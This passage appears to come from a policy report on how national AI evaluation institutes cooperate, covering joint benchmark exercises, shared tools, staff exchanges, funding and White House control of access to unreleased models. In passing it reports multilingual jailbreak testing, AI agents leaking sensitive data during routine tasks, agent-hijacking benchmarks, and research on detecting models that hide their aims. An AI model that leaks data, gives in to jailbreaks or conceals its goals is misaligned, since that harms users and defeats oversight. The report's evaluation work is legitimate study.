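| SQuAD2.0 | Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 | UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
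| SQuAD2.0 | US | No examples, chain of thought, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams had used the same examples. The three institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different token limits and extracted the model's final answers differently. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points, so its set-up had caused roughly six in ten of its original wrong answers.

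This is the clearest published case of partners helping an institute correct a result. The three British and American reports on named models describe no similar case. Singapore might have found the fault alone, because a low score on an easy test is suspicious. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also now advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's own, which could reveal such a fault. But an unreleased model may have no published scores, and then a partner's result could be the only check.

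The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. If the margins in the table are standard errors, this gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it may not be due to chance. The British team apparently used different worked examples, which could explain the gap.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differ for another reason. The institutes followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts, and the Americans spent extra time improving theirs. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American test than in the British one, and 5.2 points higher than in Singapore's, though no institute had made a mistake. The American score is closer to what the model can do with careful prompting, while the British score is closer to what a user gets from a plain question.

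SQuAD2.0's scoring method probably also contributed. Its F1 score combines precision (P), the share of words in the model's answer that match the correct answer, with recall (R), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. The formula is 2PR/(P + R). If the correct answer has two words and the model's six-word reply includes both, P is one third, R is 1 and the score is 50%. Detailed instructions to answer briefly could therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading. The pilot can't show how much this mattered, because the Americans changed the instructions and added chain of thought at the same time.

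Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had written its examples of step-by-step reasoning in English for every language, which may have lowered the model's scores in the others. The institutes concluded that they needed native speakers, and the Network's next exercise included them.

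### Languages, then agents

In February 2025 nine members of the Network tested whether the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models, worked in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the tests, and speakers of each language checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checkers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English. Jailbreaks were a bigger problem. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. An evaluator who tests only in English would miss this weakness, which an attacker could easily exploit by switching languages.

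The more useful finding was that the judge model's marks differed from the human checkers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. A team without a Telugu speaker could not have measured how often this happened in Telugu.

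Canada's evaluators judged the Cantonese answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and noticed that some prompts no longer tested anything. In one, copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" counted as a copyright violation, although the Canadian copyright expired in 2016. The evaluators urged the Network to consider local context when choosing prompts. Vij and colleagues also caution that the results come from a single run per language and that most languages had few checkers.

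The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the cyber tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the Network's largest, with about 1,500 tasks in the part led by Singapore. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists datasets with only 158 separate tasks, so most of the 1,500 must be the same tasks in nine languages. Even in their best language, the two models tested behaved safely only about 57% and 35% of the time. The two judge models disagreed with humans on about 23% and 28% of the runs, too often to rely on them alone.

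For the cyber tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then each changed different settings. This was a clear improvement on the pilot. A higher temperature made one model less accurate and barely affected the other. Faults in the test machines appeared in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models. A year later, its joint test of Kimi K3 with US CAISI allowed 100 million.

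These exercises gave the four Five Eyes members very different amounts of practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute or government office did in all three exercises.

| Country | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cyber, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Co-led and ran tests | Led the cyber part and ran its tests | Led the cyber part and ran its tests |
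| US | Co-led and ran tests | Commented on the cyber analysis | Did not take part |
| Australia | No documented role | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests and analysed transcripts |
| Canada | No documented role | Translated and checked Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and checked Farsi; analysed cyber transcripts |

Adan and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with African evaluators, argue that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give a country the ability to conduct one. Kenya, for instance, wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The argument applies to Canada too, since the published reports don't record it running a model in any of the exercises. Canada may have chosen that role, and the reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Still, Canada's language work alone is weak evidence that it could test a frontier model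 by itself.

Australia's experience is more encouraging. It was running tests with the Network more than a year before it had an institute or a bilateral agreement on evaluation. But for the second exercise it drew on researchers at universities, the national science agency and private organisations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The new institute benefits from those researchers' experience only if it hires them or keeps working with them.

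### What the Network has agreed

Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The members have concentrated on written guidance since then, after a disagreement about the group's name. Yoo (2025) reported in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* that, after Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, some members at a meeting in Canada that July blocked a proposal to rename the group. In December the members met in San Diego and adopted the present name, and the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate the group.

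The San Diego meeting also produced eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out in February 2026. Most are uncontroversial, such as that evaluators should have a clear objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain their results are. The members left five questions open, including how much information to share and whether every test should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm.

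The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a best-practice document for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document advises evaluators to score every model's output in the same way, but allows them to tailor prompts to each model when measuring its capabilities. The three SQuAD2.0 scores from the pilot would then need labels showing how much effort each team had put into its prompts. The document also advises evaluators to use separate questions for improving prompts and for the final score, since a team's prompts may otherwise suit only the questions it practised on. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for the first purpose and 20–30% for the second. Keeping full logs, including the model version, host and settings, would let another team trace the source of a disagreement, as the three institutes did in 2024.

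The document covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and uses existing benchmarks. It leaves out safeguard tests, most of the special problems of testing agents, and how to interpret results. UK AISI and US CAISI do much of their security work in these areas, so they probably learned little from it. The members wrote it for new evaluators, who have more to gain. For much of the detail, it refers readers to earlier NIST guidance and British blog posts. For advice on analysing logs, it recommends a joint paper by UK AISI and US CAISI, so the wider group passed on a method that two governments had worked out together.

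There is still no settled view on what an evaluator with little money should do first. According to UK AISI, France's institute suggested in a paper for Seoul that evaluators identify the decision a test will inform, then start with cheap tests to see whether more expensive ones are worthwhile. Singapore's paper covered testing whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. The members plan to write guidance on agents next, three years after UK AISI's launch, when agents already do much of the work that worries governments.

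### What free software provides

UK AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, in May 2024. Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, hoped it would become a "building block" for other institutes, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. An evaluator gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow (including any tools it can use) and a scoring rule. The software runs the model on each task, scores the results and records everything in a log. A second team can run the same code and, if its score differs, compare the logs line by line. A companion library contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

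The best evidence that another government uses Inspect comes from the United States. In early 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published *AgentDojo-Inspect*, code that adapts a Swiss benchmark on agent hijacking to run on the British software. The institute also fixed faults in the benchmark, and the original developers adopted most of the fixes. The benchmark is now in the British library, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* notes that the U.S. institute extended it during a joint exercise with UK AISI. Any institute can therefore download part of what that partnership produced.

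There is less evidence from other governments. UK AISI reports that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect but doesn't name them. Singapore has its own open-source platform, Moonshot, and used it for the Network's exercises. Among private evaluators, Apollo Research dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its testing platform on Inspect. UK AISI chose these examples, so they provide little evidence about organisations that tried Inspect and gave up.

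UK AISI directly helped Apollo, METR and US CAISI adopt its sandboxing tools, which isolate the code an AI agent runs so that it can't damage other systems. Apollo and METR didn't need an agreement between governments to get this help, which weakens the claim that a new institute needs a memorandum to get practical advice from the UK.

For ordinary capability tests, free tools and public guidance probably deliver most of the benefit of shared methods. They might have prevented Singapore's GSM8K problem if all three institutes had used the same scoring code and token limits. They wouldn't have closed the gap on SQuAD2.0, because those teams chose to prompt the model differently. An institute also needs infrastructure. UK AISI's playbook mentions secure places to run untrusted code, a way to audit requests to model providers, and enough computing power to host large models. A published guide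 makes these cheaper to build, but an institute still needs the money to build them.

Free tools are least useful for tests that depend on secrecy, such as those that use private tasks or jailbreaks. If bilateral agreements improve methods beyond what anyone can download, the improvement should appear in those tests.

### Pairs or a wider group?

Close allies share private test material, as UK AISI did with its jailbreak for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Network didn't reveal which model got which score in its exercises on languages and agents, and it has relied mainly on public benchmarks. But France contributed an internal cyber benchmark to the second exercise, according to Adan and colleagues, so governments outside the Five Eyes can share some unpublished tests too.

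Pairs of countries also seem to work faster than the Network. UK AISI and US CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch, whereas the Network took 20 months from its founding to produce its first best-practice document. These are very different tasks, though, and a document that ten members must approve usually takes longer than a test by two teams. The Network's pilot took about two months, but only three institutes ran it.

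A test by South Korea and Singapore, neither of which belongs to the Five Eyes, gives a better idea of what a pair of countries can do. After the Network's third exercise showed that agents sometimes leak sensitive data during routine work, the two countries' institutes examined that problem more closely. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes 11 scenarios, such as handling a refund or setting up a new employee's accounts. Each institute ran three models ten times on every scenario, for a combined total of 660 runs.

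The institutes ranked the models in the same order but gave them very different scores. Singapore found the best model fully safe in 57% of runs, and South Korea found it fully safe in 35%. Their results were much closer for individual safety conditions, with the model meeting 84% in Singapore's runs and 79% in South Korea's. Singapore recorded 71 failures concentrated in 47 runs, while South Korea recorded 81 failures spread over 72 runs. One failure makes a run unsafe, so failures spread over more runs lower the score. The institutes attribute the differences to their set-ups and agent software. Working alone, either institute would have published its fully safe rate without knowing how easily it could change.

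This was careful work on a narrow question, which is what supporters expect from a pair of countries. It also suggests that the advantage comes more from having few partners than from belonging to an intelligence alliance. Britain seems to value partners outside the Five Eyes too, since UK AISI published a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June 2026.

A wider group has a clear advantage in languages. Japan, South Korea and Kenya supplied the Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili speakers who helped reveal how badly some safeguards handled jailbreaks. The Five Eyes countries also cover some languages besides English, as Canada has worked on Farsi and Cantonese and Australia on Mandarin. The Network still has gaps, since India isn't a member and automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

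A method that Singapore, Japan, France and Kenya have approved should be harder to dismiss as a tool of American industrial policy. This argument from legitimacy is plausible but largely untested, and no developer is yet known to have changed its tests because of the Network's guidance. Broad membership tends to favour statements that nobody objects to, which may explain why the eight points of agreement are so mild.

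Both bilateral work and the Network depend on continued US interest. The United States missed the Network's exercise on agents but worked with Britain on the hijacking competition later that year, so two countries can keep working together when one is less active in the wider group. The United States hasn't left the Network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented the San Diego conclusions to American readers. US participation matters more to Canada and Australia than to Britain, because the Network may be the only formal setting where Canadian and Australian evaluators regularly compare methods with US CAISI.

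## Staff exchanges, joint funding and shared computing

An institute gives up more when it lends a skilled tester or a block of computing time than when it shares software, so such loans are better evidence of how much governments value working together. All five bilateral agreements mention staff exchanges, and Britain's 2024 partnership with Canada also promised computing time. Very little of either has been publicly reported. Canada did pledge C$1 million to a British research fund, though it is debatable whether the money improves anyone's tests.

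### Has anyone moved?

There seems to be no public record of anyone moving from one of the four institutes to another under any of the agreements. In March 2026 a peer asked the British government what it was doing to strengthen UK AISI's capacity, resources and global partnerships. Baroness Lloyd cited agreements with US CAISI, Singapore's institute and others, but no secondments (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In late 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada briefed Evan Solomon, the AI minister, on the Canadian institute. The briefing note covers joint tests, research projects and the money for Britain, but not the staff exchanges that Canada and Britain had promised more than a year earlier.

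The closest thing to a staff exchange was a study visit in July 2024, when senior Canadian officials, board members from Canada's AI research institutes and staff from its signals intelligence agency spent four days in Britain, according to the UK government's *The AI Compute Connection*. They toured supercomputing sites in Bristol and Edinburgh and met UK AISI. Canada launched its own institute four months later, and the trip may have influenced its design, but none of the visitors stayed to test models. Adam Beaumont, who became UK AISI's interim director in 2025, had earlier advised on security and defence policy in both London and Washington, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. That work was not part of an exchange between the institutes.

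Staff exchanges may have taken place without being made public. Governments rarely announce that an engineer has spent three months abroad, and they would have good reason not to if the engineer was testing whether models could help people make weapons. Lloyd said UK AISI works especially closely with Britain's security partners on national security matters, and any secondments there could easily stay secret. The agreement between Britain and Australia is also only six months old. But ministers like to publicise cooperation, and a large programme would probably have appeared in a speech or an annual report by now, so a few short, unannounced visits seem more likely.

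### Three of the four institutes are small

| Institute | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (June 2026) | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams (June 2026) |
| US CAISI | $10 million from Congress for fiscal 2026; about $15 million with a loan | No published headcount; less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | No published headcount |
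| Australian institute | A$29.9 million in total (announced December 2025) | No published headcount |

The British figures come from UK AISI itself. Its funding looks fairly secure, since the government set aside £240 million for it in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At the current rate of spending, that would last more than three and a half years.

By October 2026 the administration had renamed the American institute again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counted a $10 million loan from a federal technology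 fund, spread over two years.

The size of the American centre's staff has to be estimated. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the centre could employ 43 if it spent its whole $15 million on technical staff. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* suggests a lower number. NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, and the centre gets about a fifth of NIST's AI budget, so it would have about 18 posts if staff were allocated in proportion to funding. The real number is probably between 20 and 40.

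Canada's funding for its AI safety institute averages C$10 million a year, but much of the research takes place outside the institute. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) manages grants to academics, and the National Research Council leads 13 projects for the government. A British tester might therefore learn more from Canadian specialists at the council or a university than at the safety institute's office.

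Two specialists are 2% of a technical staff of 100, about 7% of a staff of 30 and 20% of a staff of ten. Their absence could affect even the largest of these institutes, because its staff work in separate fields. NIST's request to Congress for 34 more posts at the centre, for example, included only two for senior specialists in offensive cyber work. Lending one of them to London would halve the number of senior cyber specialists added.

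In the same request, NIST expected the 34 posts to provide 25 full-time staff in the first year and to raise the number of evaluation reports published in 2027 from four to eight. This suggests roughly six staff-years per extra report, so two specialists on loan for a year would add about a third of a report. Skilled testers should add more than that, since the 34 posts include managers and administrators. Transformer reported that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, so a visitor's work might not be published at all.

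A visitor can do more by teaching than by testing. If UK AISI lends one person for six months to another country's new institute with ten testers, it loses half a staff-year, or 0.5% of what 100 people do in a year. The ten hosts will do 20 staff-years of work over the next two years, so making them 2.5% more productive would add as much work as UK AISI loses. That seems easy to achieve with beginners. But the UK loses the staff time and the other country gets the benefit, which may be why the agreements are so vague about exchanges.

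Small institutes find it harder to send staff away. If one of an institute's ten testers spends six months in London, the institute loses 5% of its testing work for the year and may be without its only expert in a subject. The other testers gain nothing until their colleague returns and teaches them.

### What people learn from a visit

An older study of physics laboratories supports sending people as well as documents. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had developed. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no team succeeded from written sources alone. Teams also failed if their adviser had never built a working laser, and those that succeeded had usually spent time with somebody who had.

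Collins later gave an example of what the documents left out. One electrical lead in the laser had to be short. People who copied the layout of a working laser kept the lead short without realising that it mattered, so they could not have written this detail down for others. Philosophers and sociologists call such know-how tacit knowledge.

His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) is closer to AI testing because it concerns a measurement. Physicists were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors and wanted to know its quality factor, Q, which reflects how long it keeps vibrating. Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency of the vibration and τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Friction in the apparatus shortens τ, so a clumsy set-up gives good sapphire a low measured Q.

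A team in Moscow had reported very high values of Q for sapphire, and for about 20 years western laboratories could not match them. A group in Glasgow matched them in 1999, after scientists from the two cities had visited each other. The visits taught the Glasgow group practical details such as which thread to hang the sapphire from and how to grease it. They also gave western physicists more confidence in the Russian results, and so a reason to persist when their own first measurements were low.

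Model testers have much the same problem as the Glasgow group, because a low score may come from a poor set-up rather than a weak model. A tester who has seen a similar model succeed would know to keep trying, but an institute can learn that lesson without a secondment. If it scores 30% on a test and an ally scores 45%, it can find out from one phone call that something may be wrong with its set-up.

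The comparison with lasers is weaker because an evaluator can email a complete test, including the important settings nobody has noticed, while a laboratory cannot email its laser. The other team can then read in the logs what the model did at each step. Singapore's institute corrected its low mathematics score in 2024 by exchanging code and transcripts with the British and Americans, whom it met weekly. The three teams needed regular contact, but none had to lend staff for months.

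Skills in AI testing may also go out of date faster. Sapphire does not change, whereas developers release new models every few months, and a trick for getting the most out of one may not work on the next. Judgement about whether the model or the test has failed probably lasts, and people can learn it by reading transcripts with a more experienced colleague. Collins's studies cover only a few laboratories, and a government cannot use them to decide how long a visit should be. They are at least as consistent with short working visits during a real test as with a year-long posting.

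Collins also suggested that scientists report how difficult a measurement was, so that others know how long to persist. Evaluators could do the same by publishing how many set-ups they tried and how many staff days they spent before the final run. Publishing these figures would be much cheaper than a secondment, and a new institute could use them to judge whether it had given up too soon.

### What makes lending people hard

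Nationality rules are one obstacle to staff exchanges. NIST requires US citizenship for employment at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and staff work in person in Washington or San Francisco. A British or Australian tester could not be hired as an employee but might be able to come as a guest researcher. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs.

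Secrecy could limit what visiting staff learn. NIST has advertised for a chemical and biological evaluations lead with a clearance for Sensitive Compartmented Information, an American category that protects intelligence sources and methods. Long experience of sharing such material gives the Five Eyes governments an advantage over most other pairs of countries, but a visitor without the right clearance would probably still miss the most instructive tests.

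The developers' contracts create a similar problem, because a guest may need the company's consent to work on an unreleased model and may not be free to describe it at home. Government orders can also restrict a guest's work. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, a British guest at the American centre would presumably have had to stop working on them.

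Pay matters more for retaining staff than for the secondment itself, because the home institute would normally keep paying the salary. In December 2025 NIST offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A British tester posted to San Francisco would be near the companies most likely to hire them.

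Kratsios wants to attract talented people for limited "tours of duty" in government. This would help the centre recruit, but it makes lending staff harder. If somebody joins for two years and spends six months in London, the centre loses a quarter of their time.

Staff shortages may be the biggest obstacle. NIST advertised one post at the centre under special rules for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". IFP suggests that the centre could borrow staff temporarily from other US agencies, but calls such measures piecemeal. An institute that needs to borrow staff is unlikely to send its own abroad.

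Exchanges also need staff to arrange them, and both governments have been reorganising. The American centre has lost staff and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, ABC News reports. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In Britain, Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband UK AISI's parent department in July and to place the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned that such a change takes 12 months, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. Being closer to the prime minister could help UK AISI later, but it probably won't help the institute arrange secondments this year.

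### Canada's contribution to British research

In July 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian institute would contribute $1 million, through CIFAR, to UK AISI's Alignment Project. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The sum is almost certainly in Canadian dollars, because the announcement is Canadian and gives the project's total funding as CAN$29 million (£15.9 million). At that exchange rate, Canada pledged about £550,000.

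This was 3.4% of the project's announced funding and less than 1% of UK AISI's annual budget, but a tenth of the Canadian institute's average annual funding. The other backers included Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, so the fund was not purely bilateral.

Researchers could get grants, dedicated computing or investment from private funders. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart for research* gives the total grant funding as $1.8 million, but the Canadian government wrote "up to $1.8 million", which looks more like the limit for a single grant. According to UK AISI, the programme had chosen 60 projects to fund by February 2026. If the fund had stayed at its announced size, projects would get an average of about £265,000 each, and Canada's share would cover two of them.

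Whether this improves evaluation depends on which projects succeed. UK AISI says its alignment work covers how reliably AI systems behave as intended, which is a matter of evaluation, and how to improve that reliability. Testers could use a good method for telling whether a model is hiding what it is trying to do, but a better training method would make models safer without helping an institute test them.

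The pledge is therefore better seen as support for safety research that may help evaluation later. Canada also gets some say in the project, since Yoshua Bengio, the country's best-known AI researcher, sits on its advisory board. Hiring testers would have been a more direct way to improve Canadian testing soon. At IFP's estimate of what an American specialist costs, C$1 million would have paid for about two testers for a year.

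Supporters could fairly reply that Canada is good at research, and that funding a large British programme lets the Canadian institute take part in work it could not organise alone. The first grantees have also had less than a year to work. The pledge would look like a better investment in evaluation if Canadian or British testers began using a method from one of the projects.

### The promised computing time

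The computing time the UK government promised Canada in May 2024 was to come from UK AISI's priority access to the AI Research Resource, which also serves academics and smaller companies. The resource consists of two clusters, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn, and the government has committed £1 billion to making it at least 20 times larger by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

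There is no public sign that the Canadian institute has used any British computing. Solomon's briefing note on the institute does not mention it, and UK AISI lists priority access to computing among its own resources without saying that it shares any. The two countries' separate memorandum on computing, from January 2024, also left resource commitments and timing for later, according to the text published by the UK government.

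That memorandum led the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which supports computing for Canadian researchers, to sign an agreement in November 2025 with the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC (2025). The two organisations want to work more closely on large-scale computing for research. This may help Canadian scientists, but it does not give computing time to the institute that tests models.

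Canada may no longer have needed the British offer, because its government had announced C$2 billion for domestic computing in April 2024, a month before Britain made the promise. The Alignment Project also offers dedicated computing to the researchers it funds, so some Canadians may be using shared computing for research, though not for government tests.

The missing computing time probably matters less than missing staff would. Closed models usually run on the developer's machines during testing. Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost less than $1,000 with the models it priced, and IFP budgets computing at only 8% of spending on staff and overheads in its plan for a larger American centre. An institute needs far more computing to run a large open-weight model on its own machines, or to retrain one to see whether its safeguards can be removed. A share of Isambard-AI would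 have been useful for that work.

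## Who controls access to unreleased models

A government can pay for testers and computing, but it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer supplies it. UK AISI gets models early through voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express, and has no legal power to demand access. In 2026 the White House also began to influence which outsiders could use American companies' newest models, and in September British testers missed at least one important release.

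Early access matters most for models like Anthropic's first Mythos, which only selected organisations could use. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced the model, the UK government could already cite UK AISI's tests in a letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats. The government told them that frontier models' abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

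Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that testers who review a model only after launch can still find problems, but too late to help the developer change its safeguards before release.

### Canada, Australia and second-hand access

It is hard to establish what access the Canadian and Australian institutes have to unreleased models. Their published agreements with other governments don't provide for any, but the institutes may still have it, because access would come from a separate and possibly confidential arrangement with a developer.

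On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Australian institute had opened only two weeks earlier, so it may not have been among them. In September Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had its next model, Mythos 5.1. If so, neither the Canadian nor the Australian institute had it, though they may have had early access to other models from Anthropic or its competitors.

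An institute without access to a model can still learn from an ally's results. In 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British shared their results with the Americans, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The American institute hadn't yet signed its own agreement with Anthropic, so it apparently learned through the partnership about a model it had no arrangement to test. This is one of the better examples of cooperation adding to a partner's capacity.

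But the British shared only their findings. Without access to the model, the Americans couldn't try a different prompt or check a surprising score, and they had to trust that the British had asked the right questions. They could run their own tests only once Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with them that August.

US CAISI's newer agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. This may have made it harder to share results with allies, because the US government would have to approve the release of any classified findings. The other Five Eyes countries are better placed than most to receive these findings, but outsiders wouldn't know whether they had.

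### How the White House came to decide

On 15 December 2025, officials confirmed that the United States had suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain over a trade dispute, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). American negotiators wanted concessions on food safety and on rules for farm products and industrial goods. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said talks were continuing and called it "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first.

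It is unclear whether the two governments have restarted the deal. The suspension seems to have had little effect on model testing, since UK AISI tested the first Mythos model four months later and published its Kimi K3 assessment with US CAISI in July. Later American decisions about Anthropic's models affected foreign access much more directly.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that US CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The administration had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match its priorities. By then US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Developers also gave it versions with weaker safeguards.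 This could help Britain, because its American partner could now test models from five of the largest developers.

RUSI notes that, under President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the US government gets a voluntary preview of new models before any other "trusted partner" gets access, which in practice puts allied institutes behind Washington. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told US CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that US CAISI was already doing.

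US CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government, and it published again within weeks, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both are Chinese open-weight models, so officials may have lifted the pause on publishing, or they may have wanted to withhold only findings about American models. A British partner could still learn those findings, but only if American officials chose to share them.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. His office, in the White House, was later at the centre of the dispute over British access. The 2024 memorandum connects UK AISI with an institute in the Department of Commerce, so even excellent relations between the two teams of testers might not influence the officials who decide on access.

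### The summer restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5, the generally available version of its Mythos 5 model, on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national", including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to RUSI, the government cited national security and a possible jailbreak, but Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. The company couldn't easily apply the order to foreigners alone, so it cut off all its customers.

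According to Chatham House, access began to return on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order took it away within days.

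The restriction covered all foreign governments, including close allies, and many of them were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Five Eyes members were therefore not exempt. Britain lost less than it might have because UK AISI had tested both models before the order. Its non-American staff, who make up nearly all of the institute, presumably had to stop working with the models while the order lasted.

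Ticong reports that UK AISI could test Mythos 5 at some point that summer, even though Anthropic had restricted the model to selected US organisations. Nobody has publicly explained the exception. It may have resulted from the alliance, UK AISI's long relationship with Anthropic, or the company's wish for a particular test.

The June order was compulsory, but the White House handled other models through requests. In late June, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

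CNBC's sources said that by mid-July the government was approving Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of trusted partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that a White House official denied that the government approved releases and called participation voluntary. Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be legally free to refuse a request but still feel pressure to agree, because the same government had shut down two Anthropic models a few weeks earlier.

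TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that US officials planned to limit their formal security review to closed models. Allied institutes could therefore still test open-weight models, including the best Chinese ones, but would have to wait for the closed American models, which are generally more capable.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

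Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving UK AISI access. The Financial Times first reported this about a week later. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that the institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

British testers still had some access. On the same day, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos with stricter safeguards. Those safeguards block some of the cyber and biology work that Mythos allows, so the testers would have learned less about the dangers they most wanted to measure.

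De Zoete acknowledged the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, quoted by Stan, that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. In its technical account of the model, Anthropic says direct access is limited to vetted individuals and organisations. That wording is less specific, since a foreign institute could presumably pass the vetting.

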